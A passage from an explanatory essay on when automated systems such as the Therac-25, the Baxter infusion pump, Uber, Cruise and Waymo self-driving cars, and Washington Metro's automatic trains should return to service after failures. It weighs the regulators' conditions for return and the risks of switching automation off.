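| Revision 3, 5 March 1987 | Fix for the Yakima fault; a turntable interlock | Found high and low signals reversed in the circuit description; questioned the turntable sensor's reliability |
| Revision 4, 1 May 1987 | Changes prompted by the FDA and users | Approved on 26 May, subject to final test results, an independent safety analysis and other conditions |
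| Revision 5, 21 July 1987 | Results of testing and the safety analysis | Had already given verbal approval |

Many of the FDA's objections concerned AECL's evidence rather than its design. When the agency asked for a test plan, the company said it had no single plan because it had tested the hardware and software, separately and together, "over many years". It again claimed an improvement of "many orders of magnitude". The quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then conceded that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

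The users formed a group and pressed for more than AECL had offered. Some had already added their own protection, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL called redundant. In March 1987 they met AECL and the regulators and drew up a prioritized list of changes. They also wanted an independent evaluation of the software and a printed record of the machine's operation to help diagnose faults. AECL replied that the computer lacked the memory for such a record, that users could not have the source code, and that independent evaluation "might not be possible". The final plan included three of the hardware changes the users had requested.

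Late in the process, an FDA reviewer noticed that AECL's test data appeared to prove that the editing fix did not work. In the data, correcting the beam type on the screen had no effect on the beam. AECL blamed a technician for filling in the form wrongly and promised to repeat the test. That explanation may well be true, but it means AECL had sent the FDA the key evidence on a fatal fault without anyone checking it.

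### Hardware that could stop the beam

The final plan's main changes were:

- a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse, and a similar shutdown in software
- a sensor that shows operators the turntable's exact position
- interlocks that prevent the beam from coming on with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions, or in X-ray mode without the target and filter
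- a full reset after any dose-related fault, with the operator re-entering the whole prescription
- a foot switch that the operator must hold down while certain parts move
- meaningful error messages and fewer working edit keys
- fixes for the known Tyler and Yakima faults, and 23 other software changes

The independent shutdown mattered most. The old software cut the power only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a devastating dose. The new circuit cut it after one, whether or not anyone had found the programming error behind the pulse. But the circuit relied on detectors called ion chambers, and the turntable had none in the mirror position, so the turntable interlock had to cover that case.

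AECL's closing safety analysis had three parts. Engineers first worked out what would happen if each component failed. They treated any combination of software faults as a single event and assumed that the software would do nothing to limit the damage, which was suitably cautious. Then they built *fault trees*, diagrams that work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They gave every kind of software error the same failure rate, based on the machine's past performance. Leveson and Turner compare this to assigning one rate to every possible failure of a car. The trees could still show which single failures were dangerous, but their totals depended on a software failure rate that had little evidence to support it.

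Finally, an outside consultant read the parts of the code that controlled the most serious hazards. He found no way that the code for beam shutoff, symmetry control or dose calibration could fail. He could not offer much confidence in the code for beam scanning and energy selection, because it was complex and his time was limited, so AECL decided to back up both functions with hardware interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could clear any part of such tangled software by inspection, and the final report doesn't explain what method the consultant used.

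The recommendation against routine use lasted until August 1987. AECL did not issue the final safety report until November 1988, and it expected to finish installing the extra hardware by mid-1989. Clinics therefore resumed treatment up to two years before the last interlocks were due. This is easier to defend because the single-pulse shutdown guarded against errors that analysts had not yet found. In 1987 Edward Miller, an FDA official, could not say that the agency had found every software problem, but he was confident that the added protection would prevent catastrophic consequences.

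### The case against fixing one bug at a time

Leveson and Turner argue from these accidents that all complex software will misbehave under some conditions, and that testing is unlikely to reveal faults that depend on an operator pressing a key at a particular instant. After an accident, engineers can find and remove the fault responsible, but they learn little about how many remain, and Leveson and Turner warn that "there is always another software bug." The machine therefore has to be built so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe.

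The repair after the Hamilton overdose did not prevent the Tyler deaths, and disabling the cursor-up key with tape after Tyler did not fix the counter overflow that caused a later overdose in Yakima. Leveson adds that the software was highly reliable, having worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

The final plan fixed the known bugs, which was worth doing but did not prove that the machine was safe. An interlock is easier to design for a radiotherapy machine than for many other systems, because a simple circuit can recognise the dangerous event (too much radiation in one pulse) and turning off the beam is a safe response. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), written thirty years after the accidents, argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers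 specified but the specification is wrong. An interlock helps in those cases only if its designers have correctly identified what it must prevent.

### The Colleague pump

Baxter's Colleague infusion pump, which feeds drugs and fluids into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate, never returned to the American market. Baxter wrote to hospitals in January 2003 about swollen and drained batteries. It repeated its instructions on battery life and storage in February 2005, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Colleague 3 and Colleague 3 CX Volumetric Infusion* (2005).

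Two recalls of the most serious class followed that year. The July recall was for pumps that could shut down while supplying critical medication (FDA, 2005). The September recall was for battery failure, and the charge indicator on a damaged battery could also read too high, according to FDA's *Class I Recall*. Neither notice gives a number of deaths. BioWorld reported that software glitches may have contributed to three deaths and six serious injuries. Customers told Baxter that the battery problem may have been linked to four deaths and ten serious injuries, according to Drug Topics' *Hospitals urged monitor Baxter infusion pumps*. These links were suspected, and many patients on such pumps are already very ill.

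Baxter stopped shipping new pumps in July 2005, but hospitals kept the ones they had, with advice to have a backup ready. That autumn the FDA seized 7,140 pumps (U.S. Department of Justice, *Baxter Healthcare Agrees to U.S. Court Order to Remedy Infusion Pump Defects*, 2006). On 29 June 2006 a judge approved a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce. Baxter could not sell new pumps in the United States until it met certain conditions, and it had to repair the pumps already in use. It had 20 days to submit a plan (Shapiro, *It’s Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall, But The Baxter Infusion Pump*, 2010), but the decree set no deadline for completing the repairs (Midpage, *Westmoreland County Employee Retirement System v. Parkinson*, 2013).

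The FDA cleared a modified pump, and Baxter reported that it had upgraded 58,000 pumps in 55 other countries and resumed sales there. But in January 2009 the company wrote to customers about further software and battery failures that could interrupt an infusion. The FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action* counts seven recalls of the most serious class from 2005 through 2009. In April 2010 Baxter proposed to start another round of corrections in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA refused, and on 30 April it ordered the company to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in the United States, perhaps 200,000 of them.

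According to a district court opinion published by Justia, Baxter's board or its committees met more than sixty times about the repairs, and costs ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. Shareholders alleged that the directors had nonetheless consciously neglected the decree, losing the company more than $550 million. In 2013 a federal appeals court let their suit proceed without deciding whether they were right. In the opinion, *Westmoreland Cnty. Emps. Retirement Sys. v. Parkinson*, Wood (2013) described the repair effort as "protracted, and ultimately unsuccessful".

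The Therac-25 may have been able to return when the Colleague could not partly because it was safer to shut off. A circuit that turns off a radiation beam protects the patient, but a pump that turns itself off may deprive the patient of a drug that keeps them alive. Baxter couldn't make up for the Colleague's faults with a simple cut-off, so it had to make the pump itself dependable. Hospitals could also buy other pumps, which gave them less reason to wait for a repaired Colleague.

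Hospitals could not replace 200,000 pumps at once, so the final order, FDA (2010), gave them two years, until July 2012. To keep receiving parts and service, a hospital had to certify that it had a medical need for its Colleague pumps, and having more patients was not enough by itself. The FDA thus let some hospitals keep using the defective pumps until about the time Baxter had proposed to start repairing them. But under the FDA's schedule, hospitals would then be using different pumps instead of waiting for Baxter to attempt another repair.

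## Why did Uber's test cars return to the road while Cruise's driverless taxis did not?

In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Nine months later, Uber's cars were driving themselves in Pittsburgh. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, but Cruise never ran a driverless taxi service again.

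Uber wanted to resume supervised tests in a state with almost no legal power to refuse. Cruise needed permission to run cars with nobody at the wheel, from a regulator that accused it of concealing what its car had done. These circumstances, not the severity of the crashes, explain why only Uber's cars returned.

### How the Uber car failed to brake

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with Uber's driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which left ample time to stop.

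The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. It switched between labeling her "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict where she was going. It sometimes treated her as stationary and sometimes as moving along the next lane, when she was crossing into the car's path.

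About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to then wait one second, a pause called *action suppression*, because false alarms were common and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the person at the wheel time to take over. By the time it ended, even hard braking could not have prevented the collision, and Uber's system did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

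The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber gave up an independent safeguard, much as AECL had when it left interlocks out of the Therac-25 because it trusted its software.

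The last protection was the *safety driver*, an employee who sits at the wheel of a test car and takes over when necessary. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had put two employees in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut this to one.

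### Uber's return to Pittsburgh

Uber stopped its tests in every city after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state on 26 March, and the company closed its operation there in May.

Uber then left the Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. When Uber replayed the Tempe encounter through the new software, the car recognised a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The replay was good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but much weaker evidence of how the car would handle encounters nobody had recorded.

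Uber's test cars returned to public roads in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018. They drove a loop of about a mile between two Uber offices at no more than 25 mph, and did not run at night or in wet weather. Each car again had two employees in the front seats, and Uber monitored their attention.

Pennsylvania's transportation department had sent Uber a letter of authorisation that week, but it had little power to demand anything. State law allowed self-driving tests as long as a licensed driver sat at the wheel. In July 2018 the department had issued voluntary guidance asking companies for a notice of testing and a plan for managing the risks. Pittsburgh's mayor had wanted a 25 mph limit and a completed federal investigation before the cars came back. Uber accepted the limit but resumed testing eleven months before the NTSB finished its investigation.

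Uber therefore wrote most of its own conditions. They covered both the software and the inattentive driver, and they were strict, probably because another death would have ended the programme. But a company can relax its own conditions whenever it likes. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to explain how they would keep safety drivers attentive.

California had more power because Uber needed a state permit to test there. Uber let its permit lapse in March 2018, and the DMV told the company that a new application would have to address the investigations of the Arizona crash. The DMV granted a new permit in February 2020, again only for tests with a safety driver. Uber had still never run a driverless taxi service when it agreed that December to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a competitor.

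### The 20 feet that Cruise did not mention

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a side impact, but here it caused further harm.

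The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October for two reasons. First, it found Cruise's vehicles unsafe for the public, based on how the car had performed. The pullover had increased the risk of further injury, and other Cruise cars might respond the same way.

The second ground was misrepresentation. On 3 October, Cruise staff met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol to discuss the crash. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

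Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Staff did not point out the dragging because they expected regulators to see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Its account is less damning than the department's, but in both, Cruise knew about the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and did not mention it.

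The car had been operating under Cruise's deployment permit, which covers commercial service. In a companion order, California DMV (2023) suspended the driverless testing permit too, reasoning that the test cars might also respond badly to a pedestrian. The DMV left a third permit in place, so Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

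### Why Cruise did not get its taxis back

Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In November 2023 it recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned that month, and in December it dismissed nine other leaders.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which separately licenses robotaxi services, and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so losing driverless service hurt the company far more than the penalties did.

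In May 2024, less than seven months after its suspension, Cruise began testing self-driving cars in Phoenix with safety drivers. It thus resumed supervised testing slightly faster than Uber had. The two cases differ over whether a car may run with nobody at the wheel, a question Uber's testing never reached.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The suspension had made both problems worse, since Waymo expanded while Cruise kept paying its engineers without earning fares. GM ended the funding before the DMV had restored either driverless permit, so nobody knows what would have satisfied the department or whether Cruise was close to providing it.

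### Candour as a condition of return

Returning to the road can be much simpler when the problem is purely technical, as an earlier California case shows. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), small rounding errors had made a diagnostic check wrongly indicate that the car had lost its position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA found the remedy sufficient for the three affected cars. The DMV had withdrawn the company's permit, but let it drive again by late 2022 with a safety driver.

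In that case the regulators could examine the error and its correction. Misrepresentation is harder to correct, because regulators cannot test whether a company will report the next crash fully. Cruise could replace its leaders, publish an outside review and accept federal supervision of its reporting, but these steps could only make honest reporting more likely.

Candour should be a condition for return, because a regulator cannot tell whether a company's repair works without trusting the company's data. The DMV had to judge Cruise's new software largely from Cruise's own recordings and test results, so even if the new software worked, the DMV could not confirm this without trusting Cruise. Boeing's regulators depended on the manufacturer in the same way, and clinics kept using the Therac-25 partly because AECL told them it knew of no similar accidents.

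A regulator can rely less on companies' candour by making disclosure compulsory. The California State Assembly paper notes that before 2026, companies with deployment permits sent crash reports to the DMV even though California did not require them to. Rules adopted in April 2026 require these reports, as well as reports when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, which the DMV had previously learned about from social media and the news.

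Compulsory reporting still leaves gaps. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a December 2025 draft of the new rules, lists what the department may demand after a collision, including video from the 30 seconds before it. But the events Cruise failed to disclose happened after the collision. The department may ask for other footage, but it first has to know there is a reason to ask.

### Should the law set a fixed test?

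The suspension order required Cruise to stop until it had demonstrated "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The attached reinstatement request form required a name and a signature but set no test or threshold. The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* used the same standard for suspended test permits. The department announced that there was "no set time" for a suspension and that it would approve Cruise's return only when the company had met the requirements to the department's satisfaction.

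A company without fixed criteria for its return cannot know when it has done enough. With them, it could plan its repairs, and its owners could estimate the cost of a return before deciding whether to pay for it. Outsiders could also check whether the regulator was giving in to pressure or delaying out of caution. The Washington commission refused to expand automatic train operation, then approved the expansion six weeks later, with some causes of the overruns still unexplained. A written test would have made that change easier to judge.

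The main argument for discretion is that a test written before a failure may measure the wrong thing. For example, California requires new entrants to drive 50,000 test miles per phase. By the Assembly's count, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 60,000 a day, so an established fleet could pass such a test in less than a day.

The test miles would also have revealed little about the fault in Cruise's cars. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test would have had at most about a one in 200 chance of including one. Showing a low death rate by driving alone takes far more miles still. Engineers could learn more by staging the collision with a dummy on a closed track. A mileage rule would also not have addressed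 the missing video.

The regulator should probably choose the test for each case, but write it into the order or publish it soon afterwards. The FAA did roughly this for the ATR in January 1995, when it listed four conditions for flying in icing and set a deadline for new hardware. For Cruise, the DMV could have asked for staged collisions from several angles, with a person or object ending up under the car, and for complete recordings of every later crash.

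The drawback of this approach is that regulators often know too little at first to write a complete list of conditions. The FDA found new problems as it reviewed AECL's successive plans for the Therac-25, and holding the agency to its first set of demands would have been reckless. A regulator should therefore be able to add conditions, as long as it publishes its reasons.

### Waymo's two attempts at a freeway fix

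Waymo, which opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, has had trouble with construction zones. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars entered such zones 13 times in five weeks. Six of these entries happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

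On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Their software had failed to recognise the zone, or had prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

The recall covered 3,871 cars, all owned by Waymo, which updated their software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help cars that had entered one. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and passengers returned from late July, starting in Phoenix, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

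Recalls of this kind require much less of the manufacturer than the FDA required of AECL. The manufacturer identifies the defect and chooses the remedy, and NHTSA does not have to approve it before the cars go back into use. Waymo's report describes what the new software should do but gives no test results.

The remedy did not last. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo says the Route 101 entries involved no injuries or collisions.

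The recall was meant to fix situations like the Burlingame closure, so the software either still failed to recognise some construction zones or could still make the wrong choice after recognising one. The repair may not have covered the Interstate 280 incident at all. Waymo's update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can hold back traffic anywhere. The ATR-42's vortex generators had likewise been a fix for a somewhat different fault.

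### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo had a strong safety record when the DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in similar conditions, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

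The differences are so large that only a badly chosen comparison group could explain them. Still, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so a record built up over years may not describe the system on the road today. The count also ended in June, when Waymo was still installing the freeway update, so it includes almost no data on how the updated cars behave.

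The figures are even less informative about construction zones. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for only about half a year by then, so most of the miles were probably on other roads. A crash count also leaves out a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone, however close the workers were. Driving into a closure is a precursor to injury, and the DMV could intervene on that basis before Waymo had recorded a freeway injury.

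A person can therefore consistently believe that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall and that they should stay off freeways for now. Whether a restriction saves lives on balance also depends on who drives the passengers instead.

### A narrower ban under new rules

Until April 2026, the DMV could discipline a self-driving company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, days after the state had allowed Cruise to expand, the company's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to stop the whole service, so it got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service happened less than two months later.

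Under the revised rules, the department can order such a cut itself or impose other partial limits. Its Waymo order covered only freeways, so the company's service on other California streets kept running. Under the old rules the department would have had to stop that service too, or rely on Waymo to stay off freeways voluntarily. A regulator with a milder option can act earlier and on less evidence, which is a real improvement. (The Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.)

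The new rules are less clear about how a restriction should end. The December 2025 draft sets no mileage requirement for lifting one, although it requires a company adding a new type of road to its permit to update its safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles. If the final rules kept these provisions, the DMV has a more definite test for a company new to freeways than for one it has just removed from them.

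The department requires Waymo to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This is more specific than the "appropriate action" it asked of Cruise, but the published conditions contain no error rate, number of trials or requirement for independent testing. Potter reported that the department also gave no timeline for its decision. Because two fixes have already failed, the department could reasonably ask for trials at many real closures, including some that Waymo's engineers had not seen in advance.

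Waymo has paused freeway rides everywhere but is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, which gives it experience that city streets cannot provide. However, a specialist who takes over before the car reaches the cones keeps it from entering the coned-off area, so a clean record could reflect the specialist's skill more than the software's. To learn what the car would have done, Waymo has to replay each takeover in simulation, and the DMV needs to see all of them, including the ones that make the company look bad.

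## Is it safer to switch the automation off?

A passenger who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may make the same trip with a human driver, who can also crash. Switching automation off exchanges its risks for those of whatever replaces it, and the change can itself cause harm.

### The sum a decision-maker has to do

Suppose people will make *x* trips while the automation is off. Let *a* be the expected harm per trip with the automation running, *f* the expected harm per trip with the fallback, and *t* the harm of the change itself, such as mistakes by hastily trained drivers. Switching off is safer if

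*ax* > *fx* + *t*

Both sides of the comparison have to cover the same trips. If a tenth of the passengers go by car instead, their crashes should be counted in *fx*, even though the operator will never hear of them.

The numbers in this example are invented. A city runs driverless buses, and one of them has seriously injured a passenger for reasons nobody understands. Over the next six months, the buses would carry passengers on 10 million trips. Engineers estimate a 10% chance that every bus has the same fault, which would cause 31 serious injuries in that time. They estimate a 90% chance that the failure was a one-off, in which case they expect one serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries with the automation left on is therefore 0.1 × 31 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.

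The city could put human drivers in the buses, and it expects the changeover to cause half a serious injury. If the drivers cause two serious injuries per 10 million trips, switching off would lead to 2.5 over that many trips, which is fewer than the four expected with the automation on. If they cause five, the total would be 5.5, and the city should leave the automation on. The two options are equally safe if the drivers cause 3.5.

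New information can also make a pause that was safer on the first day more dangerous a month later. If inspections soon show that the other buses don't have the fault, the automation's expected harm falls to one injury per 10 million trips, and even the better drivers are then more dangerous than the automation.

### What the Metro's manual years show

Metro operators drove trains by hand for fifteen years, so the system should be a good place to measure *f*. Metro reported 144 station overruns in 2023 and 155 in 2024 by 1 October, according to WMSC, a pace of more than 200 a year. These are also counts, not rates, so the rise could reflect extra service as well as worse driving. At least one of the 2023 overruns didn't happen under manual driving, since it involved the operator who had switched to ATO without permission.

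Extra service can't explain the increase in overruns when ATO returned, though. The Green and Yellow lines had 25 overruns in their first ten days of ATO, as *Trains* reported, while all six lines together averaged about four every ten days in 2023. Human operators were better than ATO at stopping trains in the right place. Metro calls the overruns a reliability issue rather than a safety issue, according to Lukert (2025), in *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service*.

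Metro's safety argument for automatic train operation (ATO) was that it would prevent trains from running red signals, according to NBC Washington's *Metro Wants to Bring Back Train Automation*. WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024), a management presentation to a board committee, lists more red-signal violations and more doors opened on the wrong side among the problems of manual driving.

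Red-signal overruns rose from 9 in 2023 to 14 in 2024. But the commission reviewed all 42 overruns since January 2021 and concluded that ATO could have prevented only six (WMSC, *Red Signal Overruns*, 2025). Twenty-three happened in rail yards or involved maintenance vehicles, and ATO isn't used in either case. Another 13 happened on the main line when ATO would not have been available, such as during single-tracking.

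Six preventable overruns in a little over four years is about 1.4 a year across the whole system. At that rate, the Red Line would probably have had none in its first months of ATO even if trains had been driven manually, so its clean record on red signals in that period proves little.

One of the 42 incidents might also have happened under automation. On 6 June 2024, technicians near King Street station were testing signalling equipment that they had set up wrongly, and a train at a red signal received a 55 mph speed command. The operator drove past the signal and damaged a switch. ATO follows speed commands, so it would presumably have passed the signal too.

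The figures since ATO returned don't settle whether switching it off is safer. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at West Falls Church Yard* (2026) reports 11 red-signal overruns in 2025, the year ATO spread to every line. That is three fewer than in 2024, but seven of the 11 were in yards. WMSC's *Red Signal Overrun at Dulles Rail Yard* (2026) reports nine more in the first months of 2026, six of them outside yards.

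WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) counts 12 overruns in 2025 and six in the first 98 days of 2026, and describes this as a statistically significant rise of about 90% in the rate. But if overruns happened at random at the 2025 rate, six or more would occur in 98 days about one time in nine. Chance could easily account for the rise, as it could for the earlier fall.

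None of these figures are injury counts. Station overruns and red-signal overruns are both precursors, and comparing their risks requires knowing how often each leads to harm. ATO probably prevents a few rare events that can end in a collision, while causing many that usually end with passengers missing their stop. That may be a good trade, but the Metro's figures aren't enough to establish that.

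They also can't show how safe manual driving could have been with more effort. In August 2024 the Metro introduced "point and call", in which operators point at each signal and say its colour aloud. The Metro said this method reduces errors by about 85%, but red-signal overruns have not fallen by nearly that much.

### Passengers who go another way

The Metro kept carrying its passengers, but a withdrawal that cuts service can push people towards more dangerous forms of travel. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, looked for this effect after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Americans flew 20% fewer passenger miles that October than a year earlier. Annual growth in road travel rose from 0.9% before the attacks to 2.8% in the last three months of the year. Growth was strongest on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips.

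For the twelve months after the September 11 attacks, fatal crashes on US roads exceeded their average for the previous five years. Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,595 more people died on the roads, six times the 256 who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

This estimate is based on national totals, and nobody knows which of the people who died would otherwise have flown. A reply to *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, an earlier version of the study, argued that its design could not test the hypothesis. The hypothesis is still plausible because the extra driving and the extra crashes both faded after a year.

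Other cities show that the effect depends on what people can switch to. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains but did not drive more, and fatal road accidents fell. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) found in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that people travelled less on the London Underground after the bombings of July 2005, and they examined the consequences for cyclists.

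The response to the derailment at Hatfield, England, on 17 October 2000 is a closer parallel to a safety withdrawal, though it involved no automation. The derailment killed four people, and a broken rail was the suspected cause. Railtrack, which owned the track, imposed emergency speed limits wherever it feared similar cracks. BBC News' *Speed limits 'threaten rail safety'* (2000) summarises an Economist article from that November, which reported that passenger numbers had fallen by almost half and that road travel was 12 times as dangerous per kilometre as rail travel. Experts quoted there expected the extra road traffic to cause five deaths and 75 serious injuries.

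The speed limits may also have made the trains themselves less safe. Drivers had to consult up to 16 pages of altered speeds, which could distract them from signals. A spokeswoman for the rail authority dismissed the report that its chairman wanted normal running restored as "idle speculation". The figure of five deaths was only a forecast. But a government minister, quoted in Hansard's *Rail passenger injuries*, accepted that the restrictions could create risks, such as crowded stations. Replacing the rails took more than two years, according to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*.

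The FAA used this reasoning when it declined to require child seats for children under two on aircraft, because parents would have had to buy another ticket and some would have driven instead (Los Angeles Times' *Tots Still Don't Need Airline Ticket, FAA Says*). The NTSB had objected to an earlier version of this argument, saying that the FAA's projections of costs and diverted passengers rested on incomplete information (NTSB's *Summary Board Action*). U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) defended the FAA's conclusion on the grounds that price clearly affects how families travel. It is hard to dispute that the added fare would lead some families to drive, but the decision depends on how many.

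In the invented city, suppose the safer drivers are available for only 8 million of the 10 million trips. The other 2 million go by private car, at 12 serious injuries per 10 million trips. The bus trips then lead to 1.6 injuries, the car trips to 2.4 and the changeover to 0.5, for a total of 4.5. The city should therefore leave the automation on, even though its bus drivers are as good as before.

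### A fallback that is out of practice

People who rely on automation may also get worse at working without it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

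The Metro has also had trouble with rarely used procedures. On 18 February 2026 four trains lost their speed commands at Capitol South station, and a controller let their operators cut out automatic train protection so the trains could move. The rules require passengers to get off first, and limit the train to 15 mph unless the controller authorises more. The WMSC inspector found that the first train met both requirements, but that the controller did not have passengers taken off the other three or tell their operators to keep to the limit. Two days later a train with its protection cut out passed a red signal near West Falls Church, partly because the operator was going too fast.

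The inspector found that the rulebook contradicted itself, so confusing rules may be as much to blame as lost skill. Whatever the cause, driving by hand with train protection is a much better fallback than driving by hand without it, and a single figure for "manual" accidents would hide the difference.

Manual operation is likely to be at its worst just after automation is withdrawn, when people have had the least practice. During a long withdrawal they improve, but they forget how to supervise the automation, as happened to the Metro operator who overran Innovation Center station. Having operators drive by hand regularly while the automation is working would help with the initial lack of practice. This matters on the Metro because operators must still take over in slippery conditions, when driving is hardest.

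### RAND's argument for not waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, made the same kind of comparison for self-driving cars as a whole. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

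Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Introducing automation early saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in most of them over the near term.

These results come from a model and are not findings about real cars. The user supplies assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, and the model works out the deaths, as Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain. Much depends on the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If engineers could learn nearly as much from simulation and supervised tests, waiting would cost fewer lives. (Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving company, Nuro. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.)

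The argument is weaker for a withdrawal than for a first introduction. RAND compares introducing the cars across a whole country with waiting twenty years to do so, while a withdrawal may stop one company for a few months as its competitors keep driving and learning. RAND also assumes that the cars start out safer than people, but after a serious failure the regulator has to find out whether they are.

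### Why a better average may not be enough

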